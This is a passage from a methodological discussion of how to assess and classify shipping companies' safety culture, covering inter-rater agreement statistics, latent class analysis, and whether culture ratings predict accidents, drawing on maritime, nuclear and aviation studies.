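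A company can check whether a rise in near-miss reports reflects more danger or more honest reporting by sending observers on a sample of voyages. Suppose they see 20 near misses in the first year, and 5 of these (25 per cent) later appear in the company's reports. If the company receives 40 reports in total, the fleet probably had about 160 near misses. In the second year the observers again see 20, but 10 (50 per cent) are reported. The company now receives 80 reports, which again suggests about 160 near misses. Reports have doubled because people are reporting more honestly, while the danger has stayed the same.

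Such small samples give rough answers. If 5 out of 20 near misses appear in the reports, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 49 per cent. The crew may also report more because an observer is aboard. It is therefore best to look at cheaper evidence as well:

- *Harm that is hard to hide.* If injuries needing a doctor ashore and damage claims stay level while near-miss reports double, greater honesty is the likelier explanation. If all of them rise together, the work has probably become more dangerous.
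- *Content.* More reports of small events, or of the reporter's own mistakes, suggest that people are less afraid.
- *Spread.* A rise on most ships after the office promised not to punish people points to honesty. A rise on one ship, or around one type of crane, points to a hazard.
- *Regularity.* If every ship sends exactly two reports a month, the crews are probably filling a quota.

The same reasoning applies to a fall in reports. In the IMO study, a representative of a classification society said that some companies aim for zero non-conformities and that captains on their ships dispute every finding. A company that sets such a target for near misses will probably reach it, however many near misses actually occur.

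### Should regulators assess culture?

The IMO panel recommended making safety culture an explicit objective of the ISM Code, with a definition and guidelines. There is a case for the opposite policy, in which regulators enforce rules and leave culture alone. An inspector can order an owner to repair a pump and then test it, but can't order a crew to trust the office. Even the existing system is hard to test. A port inspector told the panel that after detaining a ship over the ISM Code, he had to rely on documents as proof that the company had corrected the fault. Owners who face penalties are also entitled to know in advance what counts as a breach, and "a poor safety culture" is a very vague standard.

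Størkersen's findings also suggest that if regulators required a good culture, companies would need something to show the auditor, and might buy training certificates and survey scores as they now buy standard manuals. She wants regulators and companies to care less about whether safety measures are easy to audit.

Those who assess culture can reply that regulators can't enforce even precise rules without a safety culture. Inspectors can't tell whether ships comply with the limits on working hours if crews are afraid to record their true hours. The panel also regards a safety culture as the purpose of the Code, so a regulator who looked only at procedures would overlook what they are for. The panel considers a *just culture*, in which people can report hazards and incidents without fear of punishment, essential to that purpose.

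The reply is convincing about the need to know whether crews can speak freely, but it doesn't follow that regulators should grade culture. They can instead regulate the conditions that honest reporting depends on. The panel proposes a procedure for complaining to the authorities about breaches of the ISM Code, and Baumler and colleagues call for protecting seafarers' employment. An inspector can check whether a complaint got an answer, or whether a company stopped hiring the person who made it. Assessments of culture could then help regulators decide which companies to examine more closely, without leading directly to a penalty.

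IMO's overhaul of the ISM Code guidelines is due to continue until 2028, according to PortNews' *IMO targets fatigue and harassment in ISM Code overhaul*. The plans cover fatigue, hours of rest, and protection against retaliation in harassment cases, all of which are suited to rules that an inspector can check.

### When inside and outside evidence disagree

Two signals can conflict without either being wrong. The tanker companies Bhattacharya studied had few detentions but frightened crews. This is possible because detentions mostly reflect the condition of a ship and its equipment, while his interviews showed whether people dared to report problems. The assessor should first check that both signals concern the same hazard, ships and period.

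If they do, the signal that deserves more weight is the one that a different type of company would have been unlikely to produce. Take a company with a clean inspection record on rest hours, and an assessor who initially puts the probability that its ships falsify those records at 20 per cent. Inspectors rarely check accuracy, so a clean record is almost as likely if the ships falsify (say 90 per cent) as if they don't (95 per cent). Crew members on two ships then separately describe the same way of altering the records. If such accounts are ten times as likely when the ships falsify, the odds of falsification become

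$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.90}{0.95} \times 10 \approx 2.4,$$

which is a probability of about 70 per cent. The clean record has hardly affected the result. The factor of ten would be too high if the two crews had talked to each other or shared a grievance against the company.

Favourable interviews and questionnaires deserve less weight when the outside evidence is a documented act, such as a ship sailing in defiance of a detention order. The crew may have answered out of fear, or the office may have ordered the ship to sail without giving them a say. A long list of deficiencies is easier to reconcile with good interviews, because the crew may have pointed out the faults to inspectors themselves. If they say they did, the assessor can ask which ones and look for them in the inspection report.

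When only one person makes an accusation, the assessor should check it physically. One engineer's account contradicted the digital records of the *Caribbean Princess*, and he was right about the pipe. The assessor can look for marks left by a removed pipe, compare a rest sheet with the mooring log, or ask the crew to start the emergency fire pump from cold. If no physical check is possible, the assessor should report both signals.

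## Testing whether assessors agree and whether there are three types

A company's type should not depend on who assesses it. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent assessments give the same result. It can't be assumed here, because assessors have to weigh conflicting evidence, such as a clean inspection record and a frightened crew.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of companies that two assessors classify as the same type. This percentage overstates reliability because the assessors would agree about some companies by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this chance agreement.

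In an invented example, two assessors, Ana and Ben, sort the same 50 shipping companies without consulting each other. Ana's choices are in the rows and Ben's in the columns.

| | Ben: avoidance | Ben: minimal compliance | Ben: genuine safety culture | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: avoidance** | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| **Ana: minimal compliance** | 4 | 24 | 2 | 30 |
| **Ana: genuine safety culture** | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
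| **Ben's total** | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 6 + 24 + 8 = 38 companies, or 76 per cent. To find out how much of this luck could explain, suppose that Ana and Ben had used each label as often as they did, but at random. The expected agreement would be

$$\frac{9}{50}\times\frac{10}{50} + \frac{30}{50}\times\frac{30}{50} + \frac{11}{50}\times\frac{10}{50} = 0.44.$$

Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

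$$\kappa = \frac{0.76 - 0.44}{1 - 0.44} \approx 0.57.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", but these limits are only conventions. With 50 companies, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.78.

All 12 disagreements between the two assessors involve neighbouring types. Seven are between avoidance and minimal compliance, and five are between minimal compliance and genuine safety culture.

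*Weighted kappa* takes this into account by giving partial credit for near misses. Ana and Ben's kappa rises to about 0.63 if a disagreement between neighbouring types earns half a point, and to 0.70 if it earns three quarters of a point. Assessors should therefore choose the weights before they see the results. *A comparison of genomic laboratory reports and observations*, a study of medical test reports, found that two reviewers' average kappa was 0.46 with standard weights and 0.61 with the researchers' own weights. The higher average also left out the one item on which the reviewers' agreement was not statistically significant.

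Agreement like Ana and Ben's is good enough for deciding which companies to inspect first, or for comparing large groups of companies. It is too weak to justify punishing a company on one assessor's judgement. Ana and Ben agreed on only six of the 13 companies that either of them put in the avoidance type. If Ana alone had decided which companies to ban, she would have banned nine, including three to which Ben gave a milder label.

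Kappa can also be low when assessors rarely disagree. Suppose two assessors both put 45 of 50 companies in the minimal compliance type and one in the avoidance type, but disagree about the other four, each calling a different two of them avoiders. They agree on 92 per cent of companies, but because nearly every company has the same label, chance alone would give about 89 per cent agreement, and kappa is only 0.29. Assessors should therefore publish the full table of their classifications as well as kappa.

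A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right. Two assessors who relied on the digital discharge records of the *Caribbean Princess* would have agreed on the wrong label.

### How to run the test

If both assessors work from the same file of evidence, the test shows whether they understand the definitions the same way. If each visits the company and collects evidence separately, the test also shows whether the result depends on whom they met and what they noticed. Separate visits are a harder test and closer to real assessments, but the company may change between them.

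*A hazardous substance exposure prevention rating method for intervention needs assessment* dealt with that problem by having two specialists visit 36 production areas on the same day and rate each one within a short time of each other, without communicating. However, both had helped to write the rating guide, so they probably agreed more than two newcomers would have. Anyone assessing shipping companies should therefore test the method with assessors who didn't help to design it.

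Low agreement can be a reason to rewrite the questions. *Testing and Iterative Improvement of the CEN ISO/TS 82304-2 Health App Quality Assessment* describes three rounds of tests in which several organisations assessed health apps. The study measured agreement using Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa that is less affected when most answers fall into one category. Median agreement rose from 0.54 to 0.63 and then 0.67, while the number of questions with poor agreement fell from 22 out of 69 to 5 and then 4. Most of the gain came from the worst questions, which an overall kappa would not have shown.

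### Published figures for safety culture

Figures of this kind are hard to find for safety culture. Goncalves Filho and Waterson found some check of reliability in 11 of the 41 publications they reviewed, and no evidence of any test of reliability or validity in 18. Their review and the one by Curti and colleagues mostly mention other kinds of checks, such as Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether people who agree with one questionnaire statement tend to agree with related ones. Curti and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62, but it measures how well they agreed with each other when choosing papers to review.

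A classification can be wrong even when alpha is high. If everyone on a ship is afraid of the office and gives the safest answer to every question, the answers will be very consistent.

Different assessment methods may not agree. Goncalves Filho and Waterson cite a comparison by Stian Antonsen, who described the safety culture of one Norwegian oil and gas platform using both a survey and qualitative research. The two descriptions differed dramatically. One platform can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that two assessors may disagree simply because one used a questionnaire and the other talked to people.

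Until someone publishes better figures, assessors who use the three types should measure how well they agree on a sample of companies before relying on the labels.

### Distinct groups or a continuous scale

Assessors could agree perfectly on how to classify companies even if there are no natural gaps between the three types. Doctors can agree about who has high blood pressure, although blood pressure varies continuously and somebody had to choose the limit. Commitment to safety may vary in the same way, with as many companies on the boundaries between types as in the middle of them.

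*Cluster analysis* is a family of methods for finding groups in data. In one common version, the researcher tells the program how many groups to form. The program then

1. places that many centres among the companies' scores;
2. assigns each company to the nearest centre;
3. moves each centre to the average of its companies;
4. repeats the last two steps until no company changes group.

A clustering program that is told how many clusters to find always returns that number. If nine companies have scores of 1 to 9, one at each score, a program asked for three clusters can group them as 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, even though the scores are evenly spaced and show no sign of three types. The companies scoring 3 and 4 are then in different clusters, although they are more alike than the companies scoring 1 and 3, which are in the same one.

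*Latent class analysis* assumes that each company belongs to a hidden class, which determines how likely the company is to show each signal. The program uses only the signals to estimate how large each class is and how likely each signal is within it. *Latent profile analysis* is the version for numerical scores.

Suppose that a program has produced these invented estimates:

| | Avoidance | Minimal compliance | Genuine safety culture |
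|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all companies | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Keeps true records of rest hours | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Acts on hazards that no rule covers | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Protects people who report bad news | 10% | 40% | 90% |

A particular company keeps true records and acts on uncovered hazards, but doesn't protect people who report bad news. For each class, the program multiplies the share of companies by the probability of each observation:

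$$\text{avoidance: } 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.0036$$

$$\text{minimal compliance: } 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.0864$$

$$\text{genuine safety culture: } 0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.0162$$

Dividing each number by the total gives a probability of about 81 per cent for minimal compliance, 15 per cent for a genuine safety culture and 3 per cent for avoidance. These probabilities are more informative than a label alone because they show how close the decision was.

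Researchers usually fit models with one class, two classes and so on, and compare them, often using the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC). The BIC combines a model's fit to the data with a penalty for complexity, and a lower value is better. Unlike the clustering program above, this comparison can favour a single group. *Technostress, psychosocial safety climate, and worker well-being in automated manufacturing* reported a BIC of 7,812 for one group of workers, 7,885 for two and 7,946 for three. It acknowledged that one group had the lowest value but still described three, as an exploratory exercise. A reader who saw only the descriptions could easily think the study had found three distinct groups.

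Fit statistics don't always settle how many groups there are. In *Job insecurity and work passion among Central Sterile Supply Department nurses*, the BIC kept falling up to five groups, the most the researchers tried, while another test found no significant improvement after three. *Unpacking the impact of kindergarten organizational climate on teacher burnout* rejected a three-group solution that fitted well, partly because it was hard to interpret, and chose five groups from another model. Choosing by ease of interpretation can be reasonable, but a researcher who already believes in three types will find three groups easier to interpret than four.

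A good fit for three classes is not enough to show that there are three types either, because a model with several classes can fit well even when companies vary along a continuous scale. The researcher should also compare it with a model that has a single scale and no classes, and check whether the same groups appear in a new sample of companies.

The case for three types also depends on how the groups differ. *Exploring Typical and Atypical Safety Climate Perceptions of Practitioners*, a study of building repair workers in Hong Kong, cites a warning that clusters tend to reflect differences in overall level rather than in pattern. If one group is good at everything, another is average at everything and the last is bad at everything, a single score describes them just as well. Types are more convincing when the groups have different strengths and weaknesses. For example, a skilled avoider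 does well in inspections and badly on honest reporting, while an honest but disorganised owner does the opposite, yet a single score would put both in the middle.

Most maturity models can't show whether their levels exist, because their designers decided where to divide the scale. Four of the 17 studies that Curti and colleagues reviewed assigned the level by the interval that the average questionnaire score fell into. If a designer defines five intervals, every company will be assigned one of five levels, however the scores are distributed.

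Probably nobody has made the full comparison for shipping companies and these three types. The boundary between avoidance and minimal compliance may be more natural than the one between minimal compliance and genuine safety culture, because concealing a breach is a different kind of act from complying, whereas looking for hazards is a matter of degree. But so many crews adjust their rest records that concealment may also be a matter of degree, depending on how often it happens and who knows about it. For now it is safest to treat the types as useful sections of a scale.

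### One company, several cultures

A company can also be hard to classify because its people disagree, or because the same people hold conflicting views. Lappalainen (2016) found both in *Finnish Maritime Personnel's Conceptions on Safety Management and Safety Culture*. The study involved 94 interviewees and seven Finnish shipping companies, and he also watched drills and safety audits on board.

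All the groups thought safety management was useful, and nobody called the companies' managers indifferent to safety. Captains were slightly more positive about management's commitment than deck and engineering officers were. The interviewees named written procedures as one of the main benefits of the ISM Code, but excessive documentation as its main problem.

Incident reporting shows how much this complicates a classification. The interviewees admitted that crews reported very few incidents. Lappalainen found only slight signs of a blame culture, though an assessor who had read Bhattacharya's study of two tanker companies might have blamed fear. Crews said that reports took too much effort, and that the office sometimes discarded them or didn't reply. They also said that they discussed incidents on board and made improvements without writing anything down, and during audits they talked quite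 openly about recent mistakes. The crews behaved partly like members of a company with a genuine safety culture, while the office failed at one of its basic duties.

Lappalainen concluded that safety culture in these seven companies had improved in many ways, but he couldn't definitely place it at the good end of a scale. He also found it hard to tell the companies apart by their answers, perhaps because almost all the interviewees were Finnish and had a maritime background. An assessor would have had little basis for ranking the companies from these interviews.

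Differences *within* a company can be easier to find. Kahlouche (2021), in *Organizational subcultures and safety culture in shipping*, collected 549 questionnaires from seafarers in Algeria and kept 373, rejecting those that were incomplete or filled in too quickly for the respondent to have read the questions. The most useful comparison is between 117 seafarers on one company's ocean-going ships and 89 on its domestic ships. The company moved its crews between the two divisions, so differences in the answers are less likely to come from differences in the people.

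The ocean-going ships scored significantly better than the domestic ones on six of the eight factors that Kahlouche measured. The gap was largest for top management's commitment, which averaged 3.58 on the ocean-going ships and 2.87 on the domestic ones. The safety management system averaged 3.85 against 3.33. The other four were staffing and training for safety, the involvement of the ship's officers, the crew's own safety behaviour and job satisfaction. The two groups did not differ significantly on pressure from outside inspections or on *psychological safety*, which here includes whether crew members trust each other and can admit mistakes without fear of blame.

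Seafarers in both divisions felt similar pressure from inspections, so the survey gives little support to the explanation that the company looked after the ships foreign inspectors would see, which would be typical of minimal compliance. But the pressure a crew feels may differ from how much the office considers inspections when it sets a budget. All the answers are also self-reported, and a seafarer who resents the office may rate it poorly on every question.

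Falaris (2020), in the Greek thesis *Developing a Model for Studying and Assessing Human Performance on Ships*, surveyed 1,221 Greek and Filipino seafarers and found significant differences by nationality, type of ship and age.

An assessor should check whether staff share a common view before averaging their answers into one company score. *Profiles of total worker health® in United States small businesses* used two checks. The first tests whether answers depend on the business where people work, and the second tests whether colleagues in the same business agree.

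### Assigning one label anyway

Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell (2025), in *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture*, would rather drop the concept of safety culture. They argue that researchers have never agreed on a definition, which prevents meaningful comparisons between firms, and that studying its components separately would produce better knowledge. This is a strong objection to a score that combines factors as different as training and trust. It is a weaker objection to a type defined by what a company does in specific situations, because assessors can test whether they apply the definition in the same way.

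If a regulator or customer still needs one label, it can use the procedure in *Monitoring Quality Across Home Visiting Models*, a trial of a quality review for organisations that visit families at home. Two reviewers independently scored each organisation on 72 measures, then met to compare notes and agree on a final rating. The assessors of a shipping company should calculate kappa from the ratings they made before such a meeting, because the meeting resolves their disagreements.

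If two assessors still disagree, the next step should depend on what the label is for. A regulator choosing ships for an extra inspection can include every company that either assessor classifies as avoidance, because a mistake wastes only a few hours. In Ana and Ben's case, that would be 13 companies. Before banning a company, the regulator should require both assessors to choose avoidance independently, as they did for six companies, and look for further evidence about the other seven.

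A company whose divisions differ in their commitment to safety needs a similar rule. Suppose its ocean-going ships show a genuine safety culture and its domestic ships only minimal compliance. If the same office runs both, "minimal compliance" is the better label for the company, because its managers know how to do more and don't do it everywhere. A customer who charters only the ocean-going ships should also see the result for those ships.

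The label also needs a date. After Lappalainen's fieldwork, one of the seven companies he had studied left the shipping business. Another, Neste Shipping, sold some of its tankers to a joint venture and moved others to foreign flags, and its crews transferred to a Norwegian management company. He warned that repeating the study might have given quite different results. A usable entry might therefore read: "Minimal compliance, March 2026; ocean-going ships better than domestic ones; assessors disagreed about the treatment of people who report bad news."

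## Testing whether the classification predicts accidents

Assessors may agree on a company's type even if the type predicts nothing about the company's future. A classification has *predictive validity* only if it predicts outcomes that assessors did not use to assign the types. The direct test is to classify many companies, wait several years and count the accidents among companies of each type.

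Companies have to be classified before the accidents that the classification is meant to predict. If an assessor classifies a company after one of its ships has sunk, the assessor will probably rate it lower because of the sinking, and the rating will then seem to have predicted the sinking. Studies of port state control have made forecasts before the accidents happened, but for individual ships rather than types of company.

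### Good years and bad years in shipping

In shipping, the closest work to such a test is Soma's (2004) thesis *Blue-Chip or Sub-Standard?*, which compares the best companies, called blue-chip, with substandard ones. Soma found that the safest companies had a more mature safety culture. He measured maturity by the underlying pattern of a company's attitudes, beliefs and values about safety.

This is encouraging for classifying companies by culture, but it doesn't yet show that the classification predicts accidents. It describes the culture of companies already known to be safe, whereas an assessor has to judge from a company's culture whether it will be safe. Suppose that 10 of 100 companies are outstandingly safe, and that 9 of those 10 have a mature culture. If 54 of the other 90 also have one, only 9 of the 63 companies with a mature culture (14 per cent) are outstandingly safe. A good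 safety record can also influence culture, because people who have gone years without an accident have reason to think well of their company. Finally, comparing blue-chip with substandard companies supports a distinction between the top and the bottom, but not a separate type in the middle.

Soma also found that a company's accident risk rises when its economic performance declines, and falls when performance improves. The effect was immediate, whereas people in the field assume that a culture takes years to change. It also seemed to occur in companies with mature cultures. Soma attributed this to organisations switching between different "modes of interest" while their underlying values stay the same. He proposed replacing the usual term "organisational accidents" with "commercial accidents".

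If he is right, a company's type alone can't give its accident risk. In this invented example, risk doubles in a bad year for every type:

| Type | Serious accidents per 100 ships in a good year | In a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 3 | 6 |
| Minimal compliance | 2 | 4 |
| Genuine safety culture | 1 | 2 |

The ranking is the same in both years, but a company with a genuine safety culture is as dangerous in a bad year as a minimal compliance company in a good one. Companies also don't all have their bad years at the same time. A fall in freight rates may barely affect a tanker owner with a five-year charter but leave a competitor unable to pay for spare parts. A customer choosing between the two needs to know about their finances as well as their classifications.

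A further difficulty with defining types by conduct is that a company's type can change when its finances do. Suppose a company has always replaced its mooring ropes well before the rules require it, but stops when money runs short. Its managers may value safety as much as before and would give the same answers to a questionnaire. But if they also give up their other voluntary measures, the company no longer meets the definition of a genuine safety culture. Evidence from a lean year is therefore especially useful. The assessor can ask what the company cut the last time freight rates fell, and should check the label again if its finances get worse.

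Industry-wide figures complicate Soma's finding. According to DNV GL's *Maritime Safety Survey* (2017), a presentation by DNV under its former name, the rate of serious accidents per ship was about the same as in 1995, but had been higher during the financial boom of the early 2000s. If prosperity made every company safer, the rate should have fallen during the boom. Both results could still be true, because a boom can increase accidents across the industry even if richer companies have fewer than poorer ones. High freight rates can make dangerous voyages worth the risk, keep old ships in service and create a shortage of experienced officers. Changes in how companies report accidents could also have raised the rate. An assessor can assume that a change in a company's finances can alter its risk faster than its culture changes, but not that good times are safe.

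### When crews report both the culture and the outcome

The Australian survey by Andrei and colleagues used levels of safety culture that resemble the three types. It covered 164 members of ships' command teams and 862 other crew members, on ships from 23 flag states. The researchers looked for causes and consequences of a more developed safety culture.

The best predictor of a ship's level was safety leadership, meaning that seafarers saw their immediate supervisors value and reward safe behaviour. Seafarers who thought their company put safety and welfare before costs and performance also reported a more developed culture, less fatigue and fewer sleep problems. However, the researchers concluded that giving safety a higher priority was unlikely to improve wellbeing by itself. The benefit came from balancing the priority the company gave to costs and performance. This finding agrees with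 Soma's emphasis on commercial pressure.

None of this shows that ships with a better culture have fewer accidents. The survey linked near misses and injuries to long working hours, and more than 20 per cent of respondents worked over 69 hours a week. The researchers mainly tried to predict wellbeing, mental ill health, sleep problems and fatigue. Seafarers reported these outcomes and their compliance with procedures themselves.

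Self-reports are a reasonable way to measure tiredness, but they cause problems when the same person also rates the ship's culture. For example, an able seaman who has quarrelled with the bosun may give the ship a low rating and say he sleeps badly, while another on the same ship who likes the bosun rates it highly and says he sleeps well. A survey with many such pairs would find that a better culture goes with better sleep, even though both men in each pair work on the same ship.

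Research in other industries suggests that the results depend on where the outcome data come from. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises three analyses that each combined many earlier studies. They report *correlations*, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Better safety culture went with fewer accidents and injuries, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.39. It went with more safe behaviour, as reported by employees themselves, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.61. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 5 to 15 per cent for accidents and injuries and 18 to 37 per cent for reported behaviour. Part of this gap may exist because culture should affect how people behave more directly than whether they get hurt. The rest may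 arise because the same people answered the questions about culture and about their own behaviour.

Andrei and colleagues cite a maritime study whose outcome, crew deaths, is harder for respondents' mood to distort. Lu and Tsai (2008) surveyed the crews of 31 ships in the Taiwanese port of Kaohsiung. Ships whose crews rated management's values, safety training and the physical working environment more highly had had fewer deaths. With only 31 ships, though, one or two fatal accidents could change the result considerably.

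Neal and Griffin (2006) followed people for five years, and researchers have interpreted their results differently. Andrei and colleagues cite the study as evidence that safety culture predicts later changes in behaviour and outcomes. Morrow and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, saying that safe behaviour predicted the next year's accident rate but safety climate did not. In their account, climate influenced motivation, which influenced behaviour, so any effect on accidents was indirect. If that description is right, the study is poor support for using a climate score to forecast accidents.

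### Nuclear plants one year later

Morrow and colleagues avoided the single-source problem by comparing employees' answers with performance data from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Two of the three researchers worked for the commission and the third for the institute.

The survey ran from June to August 2010 at 63 sites, 97 per cent of the nuclear power plants then operating in the United States. The researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people per site, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The final version had 60 statements on subjects such as management's commitment, willingness to raise concerns and the quality of training. Respondents rated each statement from 1 to 7. Colleagues at the same site agreed closely enough to justify averaging their scores.

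The researchers then correlated the scores with eleven measures of performance, once for 2010 and once for 2011. These are eight of them:

| Measure of performance | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Inspection findings about how the site identifies and solves problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
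| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Rate of human errors with consequences | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Level of oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

With 63 sites, a correlation has to be slightly stronger than −0.25 to be statistically significant. Thirteen of the 22 correlations for the overall score were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The survey therefore measured something connected with how well the plants ran. But only shutdowns, chemical impurities and the findings about solving problems had significant correlations in both years.

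The relationships are too weak for confident forecasts about a single plant. For example, the correlation between the survey and the next year's emergency shutdowns was −0.27. If both measures followed bell curves, about 59 per cent of the sites with below-average culture scores would have more shutdowns than average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. An inspector could use the survey to decide where to look first, but would be wrong about many plants.

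Accidents to workers in 2010 did not correlate with the score at all. Morrow and colleagues suggest that this measure is less relevant to a plant's safety culture than the others. Chance is another likely explanation. The average was 0.10 accidents per 200,000 working hours, which is one accident a year at a site where 1,000 people each work 2,000 hours. If accidents happen independently, such a site has a 37 per cent chance of none in a given year and a 26 per cent chance of two or more, even if it treats safety the same way throughout. The correlation for 2011 was nearly as strong as the one for emergency shutdowns, although it just missed statistical significance. Two years of such data are too little to establish either that culture predicts these accidents or that it is unrelated to them.

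Some of the other measures are not fully separate from culture. The regulator's inspectors judge whether a fault has a wider cause in the way people work at the plant, so some of their findings are opinions about culture. Allegations are as ambiguous as near-miss reports, but here they were more common at sites whose staff were less inclined to question things, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.48 in the two years. Morrow and colleagues think people may turn to the regulator when they lose confidence that their own managers will act.

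Another weakness is that the correlations don't account for each plant's past performance. If a reactor has had several emergency shutdowns, its staff may give the plant a low score because of them. If faulty equipment caused those shutdowns, it may cause more the following year. The score would then correlate with later shutdowns, but the regulator could have made the same forecast from last year's shutdowns without a survey. To be worth its cost, an assessment of culture must improve on forecasts made from records the assessor already has. The researchers acknowledge the limits of a single survey and call for surveys in successive years.

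The researchers found no established score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, and didn't propose one. The average score was 5.61 out of 7, so most staff thought fairly well of their plants. Anyone sorting the plants into the three types would have to choose the cutoffs themselves.

Longer studies disagree on how quickly safety climate scores lose their power to predict accidents. Morrow and colleagues summarise a study by Mearns and colleagues of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, in which the links between climate and accidents were much weaker in the second period than in the first, and the sample was too small for any of them to be significant. In Clarke's analysis, by contrast, the average correlation was stronger in six studies that measured accidents after the climate (0.35) than in 25 that looked back at earlier accidents (0.22). Six studies are not many, but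 they suggest that scores aren't merely a reaction to past accidents.

### Good scores shortly before an accident

Critics of safety culture assessments often cite two case studies. In both, a group of workers completed a survey and later had an accident, so researchers could compare the survey results with the findings of the accident investigation.

In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared a 2003 safety culture survey of staff on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, with two investigations that followed a gas blowout (an uncontrolled escape of gas from a well) there in 2004. According to Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, the survey missed the weaknesses that the investigators found and gave nearly the opposite picture.

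The blowout also shows how hard it is to give such a workplace a single label, because an assessor who saw only the planning of the well would have described a very different organisation from one who saw only the crew's response. An article in the trade magazine World Oil (2008) blames the loss of control on a culture that had put business performance ahead of safety-critical work, but credits the recovery to the crew's imagination. About 35 people stayed after most had left by helicopter. They broke several safety regulations to restore the main power, and after several attempts they pumped enough drilling mud into the well to stop the gas.

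Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues had a similar opportunity with a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force. In September 2013, 31 of its 76 members completed an assessment based on Hudson's ladder. Each of the 28 items had five descriptions, one for each stage, printed in random order, and members chose the one that best fitted their squadron. In October a crew returning from a training mission thought their assigned parking place was too tight and decided to park elsewhere. While they were turning, the rotor struck a light post.

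The squadron had rated itself highly on the matters that the investigators later criticised. For one item on rule-breaking, for example, 63 per cent chose the top description, in which crews are trusted to recognise when to question a rule. The investigators found that the crew had departed from rules and procedures several times, and that this had led to the accident. The researchers concluded that the assessment had little predictive value, and that any it had came from reading the results in reverse.

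One accident is too little evidence to call the relationship "inverse". To show that, the researchers would need data from many squadrons, with more accidents in those that scored higher. A rating can be useful even if a highly rated group has an accident. Suppose that 80 of 100 squadrons have a mature culture and a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year, while the other 20 have a 3 per cent chance. On average, the mature squadrons would have 0.8 accidents a year and the others 0.6, so 57 per cent of accidents would happen in squadrons with a mature culture, even though each of those squadrons has a third of the risk of the others.

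The contradiction also arises partly because freedom to depart from a rule is a sign of maturity on the ladder, while an accident investigator compares what the crew did with the rule. The crew's decision to refuse an unsuitable parking place can therefore look like good judgement in a survey but like the start of the trouble in an investigation. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes mistakes easier to see.

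Some of the squadron's answers had contained warnings, but the researchers based each result on the most common answer, which hides minority views. Thirty-nine per cent of respondents said that nothing changed after incidents and no lessons were learned. The investigators later found that another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier. On a question about breaking rules, 32 per cent chose a description in which managers say one thing and do another when there is an operational advantage. An assessor who followed up these answers might not have foreseen the light post, but would have had good reason to doubt the squadron's high rating.

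The two cases show that a good survey score doesn't guarantee safety, even a few weeks later. They can't show how often accidents follow good scores, because nobody writes papers about well-rated squadrons that then go a month without an accident.

### Injuries to people and accidents to ships

The result of a test also depends on which accidents the researcher counts. *One size fits all?* (Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik, 2016) examines passenger ships in Norwegian waters, which had 938 reported ship accidents and 2,704 reported injuries from 2000 to 2014. Ship accidents were events such as groundings, fires and collisions with quays, and the injuries were those that kept somebody off work for at least 72 hours. Over the period, injuries fell considerably while ship accidents rose, both in number and per 1,000 vessels.

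Injuries and ship accidents have little in common. Only 281 of the 2,704 injuries, about 10 per cent, were connected with a ship accident. Most involved falls, burns, crushed fingers and the like during work such as mooring, cooking and loading. Only 15 happened on the bridge during navigation, where many groundings begin. A ferry company's injury record is therefore of very little use for predicting whether its ships will run aground.

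Norwegian passenger ships have had to follow the ISM Code since the 1990s, so the Code didn't reduce both kinds of event. Størkersen and colleagues interviewed 47 people, including regulators, managers and crew members, and suggest that written procedures work well against injuries if crews have enough time and the procedures agree with their professional values. Procedures do less for navigation because of the paperwork burden that Størkersen also described on coastal vessels. Norwegian counties add pressure through the way they buy ferry services. They must choose the cheapest bidder if other things are equal, and most of them fine companies whose ships don't keep to the timetable.

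This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers didn't ask the interviewees to compare the two kinds of accident, and made the connection themselves afterwards. The 28 interviewees from shipping companies all worked for operators of high-speed craft, while the accident figures cover every type of passenger ship. Automation, smaller crews and changes in reporting may also have contributed, although the researchers doubt these could explain such a large divergence.

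Patrick Hudson described much the same pattern in other hazardous industries, in slides included in Johnsen's (2012) report on a Norwegian conference, *Human Factors i et internasjonalt perspektiv*. He said many had greatly improved the safety of individual workers but had made far less progress against major accidents such as the refinery explosion at Texas City.

A classification may predict injuries but fail to predict groundings. A ferry company might issue good gloves, mark its slippery decks and investigate every cut finger, yet give its navigators a timetable they can keep only by skipping rest. It would look like a genuine safety culture to someone counting injuries, but much worse to someone counting groundings. A hull insurer and a deckhands' union could have good reasons to prefer different outcomes. Each should choose its outcome before the test begins, because a researcher who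 tries several afterwards will probably find one that fits the classification.

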